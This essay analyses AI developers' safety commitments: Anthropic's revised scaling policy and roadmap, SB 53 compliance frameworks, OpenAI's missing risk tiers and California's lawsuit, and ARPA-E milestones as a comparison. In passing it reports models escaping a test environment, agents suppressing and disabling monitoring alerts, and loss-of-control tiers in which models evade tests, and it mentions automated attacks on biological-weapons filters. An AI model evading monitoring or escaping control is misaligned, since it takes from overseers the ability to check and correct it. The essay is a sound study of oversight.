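Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, defended the change by saying that it made little sense to stop alone while competitors continued. Anthropic argued in the policy that the danger to society depends on all developers together. If a careful company pauses and the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research on advanced models. Anthropic's promise to keep its own models' risk low could therefore leave the world less safe. The company added that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

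The argument is strongest against a long pause. If Anthropic stopped for two years, its competitors could easily overtake it and might hire some of its researchers. The argument is much weaker against a delay of a few weeks to repair a failed safeguard, because a company near the front would lose little. Anthropic could have kept an unconditional duty to make short delays and limited the exception to long ones, but Version 3.0 does not distinguish between them.

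Every developer can also make the same argument. If five companies would each pause only when the other four did, none would pause, even if all five preferred a slower race. Anthropic calls this a collective action problem and concludes that third parties should eventually judge developers' safety arguments, probably through national regulation. In the meantime, it intends to influence others partly by example.

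That intention is hard to reconcile with Kaplan's argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) claims that Anthropic's responsible practices spread through what he calls the Race to the Top, because job candidates tell other companies that they chose Anthropic for those practices. If this works for other practices, an unconditional promise to pause might have spread in the same way. Perhaps it would not have, because a pause demands far more sacrifice than most practices. But then the example-setting that Anthropic relies on is weakest for the most demanding commitments, where it is needed most.

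### How a costly trigger distorts measurement

Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who advocated the new policy, was also concerned that a rule requiring a company to stop once its models are dangerous puts pressure on it to declare that the models lack the relevant capabilities.

A simple calculation shows how this could happen without anyone lying. Let *p* be the probability, in the company's view, that a model has crossed a threshold. Let *C* be the cost to the company of declaring this, mostly through delay, and *H* the cost to the company of failing to declare it when it is true. A company that weighs only these costs will declare the threshold crossed if

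p × H > C, or p > C / H

Suppose *H* is 100 and the company loses 10 from a delay. It will then declare a model over the threshold at any probability above 10%. If it loses 50 from a delay, it will do so only above 50%. A model that its testers think has a 30% chance of being over the threshold would be declared over it in the first case but not in the second, although the evidence is the same. Much of the harm from a wrong verdict would also fall on other people. If the company bore only 20 of the 100, its cut-off would rise to 50% even when a delay loses it only 10.

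These numbers are illustrative, and real decisions are less explicit. The pressure can affect small choices, such as how many attempts to give a model, which result to treat as decisive, or when to stop testing. The 2024 gaps show that tests can leave out basic techniques even when nobody intends to hide anything.

Anthropic's record is mixed. In May 2025 it activated ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, without establishing that the model had crossed the threshold requiring them. This is the opposite of what the theory predicts, though the protections did not require a long pause. On 10 February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate entry-level AI research, a threshold in its policy at the time. Anthropic conceded that ruling this out was becoming difficult and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, it replaced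 the policy with one that has no such threshold.

This looks suspicious, but declaring the threshold crossed would have meant little extra work for Anthropic. Anthropic says it would have had to write a case identifying the main risks from misaligned models and explaining how it had reduced them. It had already promised a sabotage risk report for models of this kind, and it published one that day. The episode therefore does not show how Anthropic would have judged a threshold that required it to stop.

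Version 3.0 relieves the pressure because most declarations now oblige Anthropic to do less. The company now promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risks, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. If it is candid, the public will learn more about the danger than under the old policy. But the distortion could move to Anthropic's assessment of its competitors. A delay now depends on whether Anthropic has a clear lead, and a company that does not want to stop has a reason to see its competitors as close behind. Anthropic could also have reduced the pressure by keeping the duty to pause and letting someone who would not lose from a delay decide whether the threshold had been crossed.

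### Goals that Anthropic grades itself

Version 3.0 replaced many of the old requirements with two kinds of public document. The first, a *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, sets dated goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. Anthropic calls these "not hard commitments but rather public goals" on which it will openly grade its progress. It hopes publishing them will make departments work together on tasks that would otherwise lose out to commercial priorities.

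The log in the roadmap, which Anthropic (2026) last updated on 19 October, has twelve entries. The company completed two early goals by April: starting two ambitious security projects and writing an internal report on how long it should keep data. The main later goals went as follows.

| Goal | Target date | Status on 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype of extreme security for research | 15 May 2026, later 30 September | "Broadly achieved", without matching physical security |
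| Policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Fulfilled, according to an entry of 8 July |
| Upholding Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | Retired |
| Red-teaming that outperforms outside participants | 1 January 2027 | Completed |
| Automated investigation of attacks | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Monitoring of all critical AI development | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Wide improvement in security | 1 July 2027 | Open, with two areas added |

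The red-teaming result is the most convincing. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company set a goal in February of finding ways past its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounties combined, and recorded "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. It then ran an automated system on eight questions against three generations of its biological weapons filters. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other, taking one or two days where the bounties had taken weeks or months. Anthropic ran the comparison and judged the result itself, but it had described the test beforehand and published figures that a later reviewer could check. The result measures how well Anthropic can attack its filters, so it is not evidence that the filters have become harder to beat.

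The goal on Claude's Constitution, the document that describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, went less well. An earlier version of the roadmap, which Anthropic (2026) published in May, included a plan to run "a systematic oversight process" over training data. Anthropic tried this on a representative sample, found nothing its existing reviews had missed, and stopped running it routinely. It also tested its alignment arguments with deliberately misaligned models, though less extensively than intended. Eighteen days after the target date, it retired the goal while it considered which alignment goals would be most effective.

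An outside grader would probably have marked the goal as partly missed, though dropping a check that finds nothing new may be sensible, and Anthropic disclosed both the result and the shortfall. None of the twelve entries describes a goal as partly missed. In July, Anthropic had already reworded one of its promises about the Constitution. It had planned to update the public version within 90 days of a relevant internal change, and now the 90 days begin when it deploys a model trained on the changed text. Anthropic called this a clarification, but under the new wording the 90 days can only begin later or at the same time.

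The security prototype shows how hard it is to judge a postponement. Ten days before the deadline, Anthropic postponed it by four and a half months, saying it wanted to use the staff and resources for wider security improvements. It had promised to "strive to avoid" making goals less ambitious merely because it could not achieve them. A deliberate change of priorities does not violate that promise, and fixing many ordinary weaknesses first is a defensible choice. Outsiders would need to see what staff worked on before and after the change to know whether Anthropic postponed the prototype for the reason it gave.

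Missing a goal has almost no formal consequence. Anthropic must discuss any failure in its next Risk Report, and employees, the Board and the Trust can see the unredacted roadmap, but the policy doesn't require Anthropic to delay a model when a goal is late. One newer goal is almost impossible to miss, because it only requires Anthropic, by 15 January 2027, to either publish a proposal on the pace of AI development or explain why it decided not to.

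In *Risk Reports*, the other new document, Anthropic describes its models' capabilities, how they could contribute to a catastrophe, the protections in place and the remaining risk. It must explain why the benefits justify that risk and report any significant departures from the practices in its previous report. This goes further than a system card, because readers can compare what the company planned with what it later did. Outside reviewers examine some of the reports.

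The policy sets no level of risk at which a Risk Report must lead to a pause. Anthropic publishes the reports every three to six months, not with each release, so a model can reach customers between reports. If a new model is significantly more capable than those in the last report, the company publishes a discussion of how this affects its analysis. If it decides that an internal model poses significant extra risks, it has 30 days from that decision to publish the discussion, so its staff can start using the model before the discussion is published.

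In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz values the reports that Anthropic and other developers have published because they often contain embarrassing or alarming facts. But he doubts that anyone could specify a report that a determined company would find difficult to game. Anthropic addresses its legal duties under California's SB 53 separately, in its Frontier Compliance Framework.

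### Honesty and retreat

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, concludes that, on balance, honesty about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company will not follow in practice. It adds that the overall effect of version 3.0 depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react. The argument from honesty is a stronger defence than it may seem, because a company content with nominal compliance could have kept its popular promise and judged each new model to be just short of the threshold. Anthropic instead gave up the promise in public and accepted the criticism.

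But the defence works only if Anthropic would not have kept the old promise, and in that case the public had a false assurance for some time before February 2026. How long depends on when the company's leaders stopped intending to keep it. If they changed their minds that winter, they withdrew a promise they had made sincerely, but if they had privately given up on it in 2024, the policy misled readers for more than a year. Internal discussions from those years could settle this, but Anthropic has not published any that do.

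Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy. Earlier versions even included a warning that it might withdraw key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He concedes that it was still easy to get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". A commenter on his post recalls Anthropic employees encouraging this impression by describing the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. If this one person's memory of private conversations is accurate, staff presented the promise as firmer than it was in the text, and critics have good reason to feel misled even though Anthropic followed its own rules for revision.

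Zvi's earlier post, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, lists the commitment not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous among those Anthropic abandoned. In a companion post, Zvi argues that almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models remain, because Anthropic promises to make a good argument and also decides what counts as one. This is largely right for releases, although the promise to maintain ASL-3 protections does not depend on competitors and is specific enough for a reviewer to check.

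Anthropic's old policy seems to have influenced its decisions when compliance meant engineering work and some inconvenience to users, so it goes too far to say that the promise never bound anyone. By Anthropic's own account, the policy pushed it to build its ASL-3 protections, which required work across the company, though it might have built some of them anyway. Whether Anthropic would have complied with a long pause is unknown, because it withdrew the duty to pause before one was required.

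#### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, was moving more than 100 others, and might extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

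*Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, objects that outsiders never saw the original November date and will not see the day training starts. The blogger also found better evidence than Amodei's essay in a prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October, before its shares began trading. It told investors that the company was delaying the training of a new model by more than a month. False statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, so the blogger accepts that Anthropic probably moved something. The delay affected current products less, since Anthropic released two updated models on 9 November, three weeks before the announcement.

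The share price is a poor guide to what the delay cost. Nolan reported that it rose roughly 7% when the market opened. Tech Trenches noted that an index provider was adding the company to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy the shares, so the rise may not mean that investors expected the delay to cost little.

Even if the delay was real and expensive, it was not clearly an act of compliance. Amodei described it as proactive, and neither news report connects it to a requirement in the policy. The delay is evidence that Anthropic will sometimes slow down when its leaders think it wise. That evidence has some value, but outsiders cannot rely on the leaders' judgment as they could on a duty to pause, because the same leaders can decide they are satisfied and resume.

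In the essay, Amodei called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes AI can be built safely. He promised that if Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, "we would stop". This is still an if-then commitment, but the trigger is now a change in the company's own beliefs, with no test attached. Zvi objects that Amodei does not explain why he expects that Anthropic would recognise the danger, or stop if it did.

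## Compliance documents under California's SB 53

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large AI developers to follow their published safety frameworks, though each company writes its own. Anthropic and OpenAI each kept the safety policy they were already known for and wrote a second document to comply with the law. The new documents are legally binding but commit the companies to less than the existing policies do, and critics say OpenAI has not followed even its new document.

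### What the law requires

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 53's predecessor, SB 1047, a bill to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced models. He then convened a working group to shape a new policy, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). SB 53, whose text is archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), places its main duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

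SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes how the developer approaches ten subjects. These include the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous models, the safeguards it applies, its use of outside assessors and the risks of using its own models internally. The developer chooses the thresholds and safeguards.

When the company releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish summaries of the risk assessments it carried out under its framework and of their results. It can include these summaries in a system card. The company must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, although the law excuses statements that are reasonable and made in good faith.

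A company may revise its framework at any time, but it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change. Anthropic gave no reason on its policy page when it narrowed its footnote on insiders in 2025. A company that made a material change like that to its SB 53 framework would now have to explain why.

Penalties under SB 53 depend on severity and can reach $1 million per violation. Only the state's Attorney General can sue under the law, so a watchdog such as the Midas Project can accuse a company publicly but can't use SB 53 to take it to court. The law does not require audits, so the Attorney General depends heavily on published documents and on people inside the companies. Employees who assess or manage the most serious risks can report violations to him, and the company must not retaliate. Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets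 or security, but they must keep the unredacted information for five years.

### Why promising less is safer

SB 53 penalises a company for breaking a commitment but not for leaving one out. Each commitment in the legal document therefore adds an expected cost of

q × L

where q is the probability that the company breaks the commitment and gets caught, and L is what getting caught would cost it. Suppose a careful company makes 40 precise commitments and has a 3% chance each year of getting caught breaking any given one. It can expect 1.2 violations a year and up to $1.2 million in fines. If a competitor makes ten vague commitments with a 0.5% chance each, it can expect 0.05 violations and up to $50,000 in fines. The numbers are illustrative, but the careful company would have the worse legal record even if its models were much safer.

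Neither sum is large for OpenAI, whose valuation Gallagher put at $730 billion. A fine too small to deter a breach can't explain, by itself, why a company would write a thin document. But a lawsuit also brings subpoenas, bad publicity and a public argument about whether the company misled people, so L can be much larger than the fine. Vague wording also lowers q, because it is hard to prove that a company failed to take "appropriate" measures.

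A company that keeps its precise commitments in a voluntary policy could still be liable if it claimed to follow that policy while knowingly ignoring it. SB 53's text in AGORA also forbids misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. The Attorney General could also argue that the voluntary policy is itself a framework under SB 53, which defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for catastrophic risk, whatever the company calls it.

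### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, thirteen days before the law took effect. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major developer to do so. The framework covers dangers such as cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats and loss of control, and describes safeguards and incident response. Gallagher, a critic of the company, considers the framework significantly thinner than Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy because it defines risk tiers without attaching binding safeguards to them. Both accounts can be right, since a company can describe a safeguard without promising to apply it at a particular tier.

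The Responsible Scaling Policy still contained the promise to pause when Anthropic published the compliance document. Anthropic dropped the promise two months later. SB 53 would have allowed this even if the promise had been in the compliance document, provided that Anthropic published the new text and its reasons for the change. *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (Wu, 2025) quotes Anthropic's claim that under the law companies' transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later", which is accurate, though companies can still abandon them openly.

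Having two documents matters more if Anthropic breaks a promise without revising it first. If it released a model without the ASL-3 protections that its voluntary policy requires, the Attorney General could not easily fine it for failing to follow its compliance framework unless that framework also required those protections.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the documents separate. Anthropic revised its voluntary policy four times between February and July 2026, and a text that changes so often would be awkward as a legal document. If every experimental goal carried the risk of a fine, the company would probably set fewer of them. Anthropic also said it endorsed SB 53 partly because the law left developers flexibility in how they implement their safety measures. Because of that flexibility, however, the public can enforce only the weaker document.

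### OpenAI's two documents

In February 2026, the Midas Project relied on OpenAI's Preparedness Framework when it accused the company of breaking SB 53 over GPT-5.3-Codex. On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) announced a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices meet legal requirements. The document states that it is OpenAI's framework for the purposes of SB 53. OpenAI can now answer a similar accusation by arguing that the law does not oblige it to follow the Preparedness Framework.

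The new document is broader in some respects. It counts a risk as severe if a single incident could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, a much lower threshold than the Preparedness Framework's. It also covers harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections, and loss of control, meaning people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down.

OpenAI's Governance Framework sorts models into three tiers, and its cyber Tiers 2 and 3 repeat the High and Critical levels of the older Preparedness Framework almost word for word. But while the Preparedness Framework attaches specific duties to those levels, the Governance Framework attaches no particular measure to any tier. Under its one general rule, OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds enough protection. OpenAI doesn't define an acceptable level, so outsiders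 have little to check.

| Document | Trigger | Duty | Discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, since February 2026 | A highly capable model, and either a clear lead or well-protected competitors | Delay until there is a strong safety argument or protections match competitors' | Anthropic judges its lead, its competitors and its own argument |
| Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework | Risk tiers | Describes safeguards but, according to Gallagher, binds the company to none at a given tier | Anthropic chooses the response |
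| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | High or Critical capability | Safeguards at High; a halt at Critical until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard | OpenAI decides the level and whether safeguards are sufficient |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Remaining risk above an acceptable level | No deployment without enough additional protection | OpenAI defines "acceptable" and uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable" |

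### The missing risk tiers

In September 2026 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that OpenAI had not assigned tiers to any of its major releases since May: the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The models' system cards did not mention the tiers or have sections for the four risk categories.

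OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance and that it shared its findings through its system cards and safety frameworks. It added that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and that the newer document explained how its practices align with regulations. Neither answer identifies a published tier.

The allegation is weaker for some categories than for others. Forlini writes that OpenAI committed to assigning a tier in all four categories and to taking particular measures at each tier, but the Governance Framework does not go that far. It contains no tiers for harmful manipulation, so OpenAI had none to assign. In cybersecurity, OpenAI had already classified Astra as Critical under the Preparedness Framework, which readers can match to Tier 3 by comparing the two definitions. Omitting the cybersecurity tier therefore made the disclosure less clear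 more than it concealed a danger.

Loss of control is different because the Preparedness Framework has no equivalent rating. At Tier 1, a model deceives people only in narrow scenarios with heavy prompting. At Tier 2, it can reliably avoid detection by many kinds of tests, including monitoring its written reasoning. At Tier 3, monitoring can't reliably show whether the model is evading human control. After OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July, readers had good reason to want to know which tier Astra was in.

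If OpenAI assigned Astra a loss-of-control tier internally, that tier was a result of an assessment under its framework, and SB 53 requires OpenAI to publish a summary of such results. If it assigned no tier, it would have to show that assigning one was not appropriate or practicable. It could make a respectable argument for this, since it calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory, and a model that can hide from tests is hard to assign to a tier. But it has not made that argument in its published replies to Forlini.

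OpenAI could also argue that the law requires summaries but does not prescribe labels. A system card that reported tests for deception and sabotage might satisfy SB 53 without mentioning a tier. This is probably OpenAI's best defence, although it would leave readers to work out what the results mean under the framework.

An internal record could show how serious the omission was. The Governance Framework requires OpenAI to document why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions could invalidate that judgment. If OpenAI wrote this document for Astra before the release and discussed loss of control in terms of the tiers, it used its framework and failed only to publish the result. If OpenAI never wrote the document, or wrote it after the accusation, the framework probably had little influence on the release.

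ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), an entry in a log of changes to companies' policies, contains no sign of a correction to the framework. It records an edit to the framework's web page on 10 September that removed a loading indicator and reformatted the title. The entry covers only the web page, not the document it links to.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Two months later, on 16 November, the California Attorney General announced a lawsuit against OpenAI on different grounds. The suit alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards (*It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). It centres on the attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents, so a court could rule without deciding whether OpenAI should have published risk tiers.

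The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. This may be because the older laws offer stronger remedies. SB 53 provides only fines when a company breaks its framework, but Attorney General Rob Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, he also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation. The maximum fine for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million, 400 times as much. Unfair competition law also covers unlawful practices in general, so a breach of SB 53 could still become relevant.

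The complaint alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" while assuring the public that its testing was safe, and that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) adds that Bonta cited OpenAI's own report in October that internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This resembles exploiting gaps in monitoring, which the Governance Framework gives as an example of Tier 2 behaviour, though one example would not establish that a model belongs in that tier.

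OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the company's stronger safeguards and its technical and independent reports on the incident. No court had ruled on the claims when IBTimes UK published its report.

The two sides also disagree about access to records. The California Attorney General claims OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. Pusateri says the company has engaged constructively. If the complaint is right, even the only official who can enforce SB 53 has struggled to get the internal evidence that would show whether a company follows its policies.

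### Who should write the standards

New York and the European Union also rely on companies' own frameworks. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, requires developers to publish frameworks and follow them, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI places similar obligations on companies that sign it. Gallagher objects that all three regimes largely leave companies to decide what their frameworks contain and to verify their own compliance.

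The EU code seems somewhat more demanding than SB 53. OpenAI's Governance Framework is its framework in California, but in Europe it is only the public summary of a Safety and Security Framework. OpenAI promises to write a remediation plan if it finds that it has not followed its framework, but only for the purposes of the EU code. For models covered by EU law, it will also update its report on a model if its reasons for accepting the risks no longer hold. These duties are useful, but OpenAI makes the first judgment about whether they apply.

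The policy analyst Dean Ball considers SB 53's lack of detailed rules arguably a strength. As Gallagher summarises his view, the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, so technologists should lead. The Governance Framework gives this argument some support. If OpenAI's own specialists consider most of their loss-of-control tiers exploratory, legislators would have trouble writing better ones, and a bad test put into law could last for years.

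Gallagher accepts that policymakers should not write the technical standards but doesn't think it follows that companies should. In the US, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, an expert non-profit, writes the accounting rules that companies must follow, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal regulator, oversees the board. A company therefore cannot improve its reported profits by inventing its own definition of profit, whereas an AI company can do something very similar when it defines an acceptable level of risk.

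Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed another arrangement, which they call regulatory markets. The government would set the outcomes it wants and license private regulators, which would compete to develop ways to achieve them. Competition could help regulatory methods keep up with the technology, but it could also encourage regulators to attract AI companies by being lenient. The plan therefore depends on the government being able to recognise lax regulators and revoke their licences.

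An independent body could standardise the form of a commitment before anyone agrees on the right thresholds. Accounting is an imperfect model for this, because accountants mostly measure past transactions, while AI developers must estimate the chance of disasters that may never happen. But the body could still require every tier to have a stated safeguard and every system card to give the model's tier or explain its absence. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the EU code, offers sample wording the body could start from. Required audits would not be a substitute for such standards, because an auditor could truthfully pass a company that had followed an almost empty document.

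OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) recommends building national rules on the emerging state laws and strengthening CAISI, the federal government's centre for AI standards. Strengthening CAISI could eventually produce an independent standard-setter, but copying SB 53 into federal law without one would extend the law's main weakness to the whole country. The White House's March 2026 recommendations, as Gallagher describes them, would instead override state AI laws without requiring companies to have safety frameworks.

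## ARPA-E's project milestones

Unlike California's Attorney General, who depends mostly on what AI companies publish, a research funder can ask for a grantee's data every few months and stop paying if the work goes badly. ARPA-E, the US Department of Energy's agency for high-risk energy research, uses both powers more than most public funders do. If close supervision can keep commitments from becoming ceremonial, it should have done so at ARPA-E.

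Congress authorised ARPA-E in 2007, modelled on the military research agency DARPA, and first funded it in 2009. The agency has since spent more than $4.2 billion on over 1,700 projects, according to Hiar (2026), *Trump funding cuts threaten US energy innovation, National Academies warns*. The best public evidence on how it manages them is in *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), a review by the National Academies, the country's main scientific advisory body. Two consultants to the review, Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney, compiled the agency's internal records during visits to its offices and removed anything that would identify an applicant.

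### How ARPA-E sets and changes milestones

Each programme starts from a technical target. In 2010, for example, ARPA-E asked for electric car batteries that would cost $250 per kilowatt-hour or less, when a typical system cost $800 to $1,200 (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024, *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*). Teams propose their own milestones, timeline and budget when they apply. Selected teams then negotiate the final milestones with a *programme director*, a scientist or engineer hired by the agency for about three years. The average award in the 2017 assessment was $2.3 million, and projects initially ran for between six months and four years.

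Some of the milestones are *go/no-go* milestones, and missing one calls the whole project into question. The law requires ARPA-E to use them and, according to the National Academies, obliges programme directors to recommend ending projects that fail to meet expectations. ARPA-E does not automatically end a project that misses a go/no-go milestone, whereas DARPA did in the 2000s.

Every quarter, each team submits a written report and then meets its programme director. In slides for a project kickoff meeting, ARPA-E (2024) asks teams to assess their own milestones in enough detail to justify the status they claim. Milestones that are due or overdue take up most of the quarterly meeting. The programme director then rates the project green if it is on track, yellow if it has missed milestones but can recover, and red if it has missed a go/no-go milestone and may not recover. The final rating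 therefore comes from the funder, whereas Anthropic grades its own progress on the goals in its roadmap.

When a team misses a milestone, the programme director tries to find out why. If the target was too ambitious, the director and the team may lower, postpone or drop it. After an easy success, they may make the later milestones harder. The director can also recommend a larger or smaller budget, a longer or shorter project, or termination.

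*Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) describes these powers as *real options*, a term from finance for the right to expand, shrink or abandon an investment as information comes in. Suppose a project costs $1 million in its first year and $2 million after that, and the first year shows that half of such projects are hopeless. A funder that stops those projects spends an average of $2 million per project instead of $3 million, without losing any successes. It can therefore afford to start riskier projects, but only if someone actually stops the hopeless ones.

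### Frequent misses and rare terminations

The records in the 2017 assessment cover ARPA-E's first six years, up to the end of 2015. Their quarterly project ratings are a close substitute for a simple count of missed milestones, which the records do not include. Programme directors rated 55% of project quarters green, 38% yellow and 7% red. Yellow and red both mean that a project was behind on at least one milestone, so projects were behind in 45% of project quarters. Only 9% of projects stayed green throughout, and 39% were red at least once, so directors were clearly not giving green ratings automatically.

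The ratings also tended to persist from one quarter to the next.

| Rating this quarter | Red next quarter | Yellow next quarter | Green next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| Yellow | 8% | 71% | 21% |
| Green | 1% | 21% | 78% |

About a third of red projects had a better rating a quarter later. The table has no column for termination, so it describes only projects that were still running.

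ARPA-E has a reputation for being ruthless with projects that fail to progress, and Physics Today's *ARPA–E can't reach the promised land alone* explains that a manager can quickly terminate them. But in the 2017 records, ARPA-E had ended only 25 projects early. The National Academies report this figure for a sample of 440 completed projects, but elsewhere they give the sample as 234. The 440 probably include unfinished projects, because ARPA-E had started only 471 by the end of 2015 and about half were still running. The termination rate was therefore either 6%, in a sample where more projects could still be terminated, or 11%.

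Either termination rate is low compared with the share of projects that got into serious trouble. Assuming the figures for terminations and red ratings come from the same sample, ARPA-E ended roughly one in seven of the projects that were ever rated red, or one in four if the smaller sample is correct. The rest missed a go/no-go milestone and continued.

Letting projects continue after consecutive red quarters may have been good management. A rule that ended every project after two red quarters would also end one whose lead scientist had been ill for a few months, and some ARPA-E projects recovered from consecutive red quarters and ran to full term. The National Academies treat this discretion as a strength. But projects would also have continued if programme directors simply disliked ending ones they had helped to design.

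Milestones changed often. At least 45% of projects had a milestone added or deleted, and 17% had such changes in at least 25% of the periods measured. These figures are minimums because the agency's database did not record changes to the target or date of an existing milestone. On average, budgets grew by $0.2 million, or about 9% of the average award, and projects ran half a year longer than planned.

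Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues (2018), in *Funding Breakthrough Research*, found that expansions of both kinds were more common than cuts. Projects with good ratings were likely to get more money, while those that missed major milestones were far more likely to end early. Goldstein and Kearney (2020) also found that programme staff changed timelines especially often, and that the changes depended more on poor performance than on strong. These findings support each other less than they seem to, because the same small group of researchers worked on all of them, using the same agency's records.

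Failure to meet milestones was the most common reason for early termination, and 22 of the 25 terminated projects were rated red at the end. A change of programme director did not predict termination, even after Goldstein and Kearney controlled for the type of organisation, the size of the award and the planned length. The link between red ratings and termination is good evidence that the ratings had some influence, since purely ceremonial ratings would have had no connection with what happened next. This evidence is weaker than it looks, however, because the programme director who gave the rating also made the recommendation on termination, and a director who had already decided to end a project had good reason to mark it red.

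### What the records leave out

A yellow project had a 21% chance of being green the next quarter. The team may have caught up, or the director may have lowered the target until the team was no longer behind. The database records both as green, although the first is a recovery and the second might be nominal compliance. Goldstein and Kearney found that milestone changes and ratings were correlated, but they could not establish which caused which. They would have needed a systematic record of why each milestone changed, which ARPA-E did not keep, and a comparison group of projects without active management, which would be extremely difficult to create in a government programme.

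The effect of cutting a project is also unclear. Projects that ARPA-E shortened or reduced were less likely to generate short-term research outputs than projects that ended up a similar size without cuts. Programme directors may have correctly identified the weak projects, or losing part of the budget may have disrupted work that would otherwise have produced something. Patents and papers are a limited measure because an agency like ARPA-E hopes that one great success will make up for many failures, and six years is too short to tell whether a project it ended would have been that success.

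The assessment also reports no forecasts, which matters more for judging stretch milestones, because outsiders cannot tell which misses the programme directors had expected. The directors may not always have known either. The programme director changed at least once in 70% of projects, so the person judging a miss was often not the one who had agreed to the milestone. Unless the first director had recorded the odds of success, the new one would have had to guess whether the team had missed an achievable milestone or one that nobody expected it to meet.

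### What a miss teaches the funder

Those odds matter because they determine how much anyone can learn from a miss. Suppose a funder thinks a team is equally likely to be strong or weak. Let *s* be the chance that a strong team hits the target and *w* the chance that a weak team does. After a miss, Bayes' rule gives

P(strong | miss) = (1 − s) / [(1 − s) + (1 − w)]

and after a hit,

P(strong | hit) = s / (s + w)

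The figures below are illustrative and do not come from ARPA-E.

| Target | Strong teams hit it | Weak teams hit it | P(strong) after a miss | P(strong) after a hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious | 40% | 20% | 43% | 67% |
| Extreme | 5% | 1% | 49% | 83% |
| Intermediate | 70% | 30% | 30% | 70% |

Missing the ambitious target lowers the funder's estimate that a team is strong from 50% to 43%, a modest but usable change. Missing the extreme target lowers it only to 49%, because nearly all teams miss it, whether strong or weak. A team would have to miss about seven separate extreme targets to lose as much credibility as it would by missing one ambitious target. Hitting the extreme target would be impressive, but it would happen only 3% of the time, and otherwise the funder would have paid for the work and learned almost nothing about the team.

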